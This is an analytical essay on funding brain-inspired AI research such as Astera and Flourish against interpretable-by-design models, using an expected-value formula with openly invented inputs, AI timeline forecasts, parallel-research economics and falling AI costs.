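value = w × t × a × g − h

Here w is the chance that the research produces a working system, t is the chance that it does so before someone builds very powerful AI by the usual methods, and a is the chance that leading developers then adopt the system. The safety gain, g, is how far adoption would lower the probability of an AI disaster, compared with ordinary AI of the same date. The last term, h, is the added risk from speeding up AI in general. It is not multiplied by the other terms because a programme can give AI companies useful ideas without producing the safer system.

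The table shows this calculation for two imaginary projects. All the inputs are invented. Gains, harms and values are in percentage points of disaster risk.

| | Ten-year brain programme | Two-year interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it works | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of adoption | 30% | 40% |
| Safety gain | 10 | 2 |
| Harm from speeding up AI | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance it is in time, if powerful AI comes soon | 10% | 50% |
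| Chance it is in time, if powerful AI comes late | 80% | 100% |
| Value if AI comes soon | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Value if AI comes late | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Value if both are equally likely | 0.085 | 0.13 |

The two projects are equally good if powerful AI is decades away. If it is close, the brain programme does slight harm, even though its promised safety gain is five times as large. With these numbers, the programme is still worth something until the funder is about 90% sure that powerful AI will come soon, but the quicker project is the better choice well before that.

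The fixed harm is probably too high for the early case, because a neuroscience programme with no results by 2028 is very unlikely to have sped up that year's AI. If the harm in that case is zero, the programme's value rises to 0.03 and the interpretable model's to 0.12.

The safety gain matters just as much as the timing, and funders know less about it. If the gain from the brain programme were one point instead of ten, the programme would do net harm on either timeline. The model also leaves out money. A project with a positive value still isn't worth a billion dollars if the same money could buy something better.

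### How long is there?

Forecasters disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, and some have changed their minds quickly. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

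Lifland and colleagues relied most on one new piece of evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. In their August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported that their timelines had hardly changed.

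Such a big revision may be the right response to surprising news, but outsiders can't check the news well. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

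Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason not to dismiss forecasts of short timelines, though predicting 18 months of progress is much easier than predicting when AI will replace the best researchers.

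Others think the short forecasts rest on measurements that overstate AI's abilities. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of the longest task AI can do with 80% reliability. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as what OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as what Google found.

A funder can reasonably take both the short forecasts and the doubts about them seriously. A ten-year programme that starts now is a bet that the short forecasts are wrong, and its backers should say so. Even a two-year project would finish after 2027, so if Lifland and colleagues are right, almost nothing that starts today will be ready in time unless developers follow their recommendation to slow down.

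### Several small bets or one large one

In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson made the classic case for parallel research in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts*. When a project begins, nobody can estimate very well which design will turn out best. Early work usually costs little compared with full development, and it teaches people a lot. So it can make sense to start several designs, compare their early results, and then pay for full development of the most promising one.

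Suppose a funder has $1 billion and ten ideas, each with a 10% chance of being sound. Putting everything into one idea gives a 10% chance of success. Instead, the funder could spend $20 million on a trial of each idea and give the remaining $800 million to one that passes. Assume that this is still enough money, that a sound idea passes its trial 80% of the time and that an unsound one passes 10% of the time. Then

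P(sound, given a pass) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47%

There is about an 84% chance that at least one idea passes, and the funder backs a sound idea about 40% of the time, four times as often as before. These numbers are invented too, and the result depends heavily on how good the trial is. If sound ideas passed 50% of the time and unsound ones 40%, the funder would back a sound idea only about 12% of the time, and would have spent $200 million to learn almost nothing. The ideas also have to rest on different assumptions. If ten laboratories all assume that a map of the cortex will reveal its algorithm, they will all fail if it doesn't.

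The managers of the American atomic bomb project in the Second World War pursued several methods of producing bomb material at once. In late 1942 they dropped one of them, the gas centrifuge, which was having mechanical trouble. Centrifuges later became the standard way to enrich uranium, but dropping them was still sensible for a project that had to finish during the war.

Some research only works on a large scale. A wiring diagram of a brain, for example, may be useless if nine-tenths of the connections are missing. But a funder can still divide such a project into stages and agree on a stopping rule before each one. The rule should name a measurement, a date and a person who will decide. For a new kind of language model, the rule might be to stop after 18 months unless the design matches an ordinary baseline at three model sizes with no more than twice the computation. Without such a rule,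 a programme with a fixed vision can continue after its goal has been quietly replaced, as the Human Brain Project did.

The main objection to stopping rules is that they would have ended research on neural networks several times before 2012. So failing a test should end large spending on an idea, but not all work on it. A few academics with small grants kept neural network research going, and those grants cost very little compared with what the idea turned out to be worth.

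### Five questions for a new programme

The earlier record supports asking five things about a proposal:

1. *Is there a near-term test?* It should give a result within a year or two, and it has to be possible to fail it. Blue Brain had no such test of progress towards intelligence.
2. *Who can stop or redirect the work?* At least one of these people should have nothing to lose if it stops.
3. *Does the pitch name a weakness that current AI still has?* IARPA wanted algorithms that needed few labelled examples, and ordinary networks had made great progress on that before the MICrONS map was finished.
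4. *Is the safety claim measured or assumed?* "Brain-like" is a description of a design, not evidence about how it will behave.
5. *Who would adopt the result?* A safer system that stays in a laboratory protects nobody.

To help estimate the harm term in the formula, a funder can also ask what an AI company would do with the results if the programme got only halfway.

### Astera

The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the biologist Seemay Chou founded the Astera Institute, a philanthropic organisation. In December 2025 it hired Doris Tsao, known for her work on how the brain recognises faces, to lead a neuroscience programme with over $600 million for the next decade, according to Astera (2025). Two months later it hired Dileep George, formerly of Numenta, Vicarious and DeepMind, to lead its work on artificial general intelligence. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired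 AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) put the commitment at over $1 billion for the coming decade. Neither announcement makes clear whether the two sums overlap.

Tsao's half of the programme starts from a real hypothesis, which is a big improvement on the Human Brain Project. She and her colleagues suspect that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, much as a language builds sentences from words. They plan to record many neurons at once while an animal sees and does different things, and use the recordings to work out the units and rules. Then they will stimulate neurons in new combinations to try to create or change what the brain represents. If they have found the units for "red" and "square", activating both in the right way should make the brain respond as it would to a red square, and a different response would mean something is wrong with the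 theory.

Astera has announced no date for this test and no result that would end the programme. It also expects the approach to speed up understanding "whether or not our hypothesis proves fully correct", which is probably true but would let almost any outcome count as a success. George's team, which works on software, could test its ideas much sooner. McCaleb lists the problems the team will work on, such as continual learning and memory, but gives no target scores.

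*Sharpening Astera's focus* (McCaleb and Chou, 2026) says that each division has a leader with "CEO-like authority" and that McCaleb and Chou expect to keep adapting. McCaleb is chief executive of the neuroscience and AI divisions, so he can stop the work or change its direction quickly, without first persuading 112 institutions. But he also chose the approach and funds it, and Astera has not described any outside evaluator like the laboratories that were to test the MICrONS algorithms.

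McCaleb's pitch names several weaknesses in current AI. One is that it can't handle "long-range planning that requires maintaining coherent goals across complex action sequences." METR's *time horizon* is a fairly direct check on this. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

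P(success) = 1 / (1 + (task length / h)^b)

where h is now the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 0.86, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since added much longer tasks and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. If horizons kept doubling at the original rate, they would have reached about 32 hours by November 2026, after five doublings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler,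 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Even at the low end of that range, the horizon would be about 14 hours, which is longer than a working day. A model can't finish a task that long without keeping to a goal through many actions, so McCaleb's claim is no longer true as he stated it.

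A narrower version of that claim still holds. METR also gave models tasks that depend on judgement, including designing new tests for AI, and Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the results useful. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the research group tried six leading models on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Current AI seems to plan well when its answers can be checked, and worse when success is vague or takes a long time to show. Astera could fairly aim at that weakness, or at continual learning, which time horizons don't measure, but it should expect ordinary models to keep improving at both.

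McCaleb assumes that Astera's approach will be safer. He expects systems built on biological principles to be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive", but he cites no experiment that shows this and describes none that would. Tsao's best-known work is on the cortex. If Byrnes is right that human kindness depends on innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, Astera is starting with the part of the brain that makes AI more capable and leaving until later the part that might make it care about people.

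Astera publishes its work openly, so any AI company could easily adopt a better learning algorithm from George's team without having to adopt the safety ideas as well. Open publication therefore raises both the chance of adoption and the potential harm.

Astera's best reply is that neuroscience has changed since 2013. The Human Brain Project was meant to simulate what scientists could not yet measure. Scientists can now record from far more neurons and activate chosen ones, so they can test a theory by intervening, and AI can help to analyse the recordings. Astera's $1 billion over ten years is also tiny by the industry's standards. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 billion every nine days. When nearly all the money follows one approach, a small amount spent on a different one may teach the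 field more than the same amount spent on the dominant one. Nelson's argument supports this, and McCaleb and Chou themselves want "many shots on goal", but the argument would support Astera's bet more strongly if Astera published the tests it would use to tell which attempts had failed.

### Flourish

Flourish is a company, so it has to convince investors rather than a philanthropist. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who earlier led the creation of Microsoft's Internet Explorer, founded it in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. In *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, Deutscher (2026) reported in June that the company had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. About a fifth of the money came from Bezos. Another investor is Catalio, a healthcare fund co-founded by Jacob Vogelstein, who set up MICrONS.

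The company is looking for the brain's "core algorithm". It plans to build a laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, the same structures that Blue Brain set out to model in 2005. It wants to use the results to design new kinds of model, not new chips, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*.

Flourish says that a data-centre graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, and it hopes to cut that by more than a factor of ten. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, which is a long time given how fast AI costs are falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks, and found that it falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January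 2025, the price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

The decline is fastest just after a score first becomes possible, and after two years it slows to about 4.7-fold a year. Earlier estimates also vary a lot, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of only 3.23-fold a year for a set of competition maths problems. The table shows what each rate would mean for Flourish if it continued.

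| Price falls each year by a factor of | Time to become ten times cheaper | Total fall in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (average) | 11 months | about 370,000-fold |
| 4.7 (two years after a score is first reached) | 18 months | about 2,300-fold |
| 3.23 (a low earlier estimate) | 2 years | about 350-fold |

The last column is not a forecast, since no price can fall that fast forever. But even at the slowest rate, ordinary AI would become ten times cheaper in less than half the time Flourish expects to need. To have a tenfold advantage in 2031, Flourish's design must use a tenth of the energy of the best ordinary models of that year, rather than those of 2026.

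This comparison is a little unfair to Flourish because it uses price in place of energy. Competition lowers prices without saving electricity, and a commenter on Roodman and Bye's post noted that AI companies may be selling at a loss. But losses could hardly explain most of a 725-fold drop, and many of the changes that make AI cheaper, such as smaller models that do the same job, also save energy.

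Flourish can also reply that people have not bought less AI as it has become cheaper. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, even as the price of each answer falls sharply. If a brain-like design saved energy on top of every other improvement, the saving would be worth billions of dollars. On a phone, where the battery limits energy use, it could determine whether a model can run at all. Brain mapping has also improved, so the successors to MICrONS start with better software and the prospect of cheaper methods. Vogelstein knows better than almost anyone how little MICrONS did for AI, and his fund invested anyway. That is some evidence in Flourish's favor, though investors in new companies expect most of their investments to fail.

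Flourish has a near-term test, which is more than Astera can offer so far. It plans to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices and is reportedly in talks with a chipmaker. Engineers could compare that model's energy use on a real chip with that of an ordinary model of the same ability. But if the first product comes out before the maps, its success won't show that the maps were useful. Numenta also ended up selling a product that worked, but it was a way to speed up ordinary neural networks.

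The investors can stop Flourish by refusing to give it more money. They are not all independent of the company, since Reardon is a venture partner at Lux Capital, one of the main backers, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026). They can also fund other attempts to make AI more efficient. A young laboratory called Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion in October 2026 to train AI with less data and computing power, according to Stanciuc's *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026). If Flapping Airplanes succeeds first, Flourish's design will have to beat its results as well.

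The published accounts of Flourish's plan discuss energy and learning, not safety, so they give a funder who cares about safety no basis for estimating g. The harm term is easier to estimate, because a cheap model that keeps learning on millions of devices would be both more capable and harder to check. So far there is no reason to count Flourish as a bet on safer AI, though it may be a good investment.

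### An interpretable model

The answers to the same questions are different for AI that is interpretable by design. A team can easily test this approach within months by training small models with and without the constraint and comparing them. A bad result can also redirect the work quickly, as it did at OpenAI. The weakness it targets remains, because people can't yet list what a powerful model has learned to pursue, and better scores on maths or coding don't change that.

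The safety claim has been partly tested. OpenAI's researchers used their explanation of one small circuit to predict mistakes that the model then made, which is more than anyone has done for the claim that brain-like AI would have human values. But the models were small and the tasks simple, and nobody has shown that the method would expose a dangerous goal in a large model.

Adoption is the hardest part. Banks, hospitals and courts have to justify individual decisions, so they might accept a somewhat weaker model that they can inspect. But they don't build frontier models, and the companies that do probably won't accept a noticeable loss of ability unless a regulator requires their competitors to accept it too.
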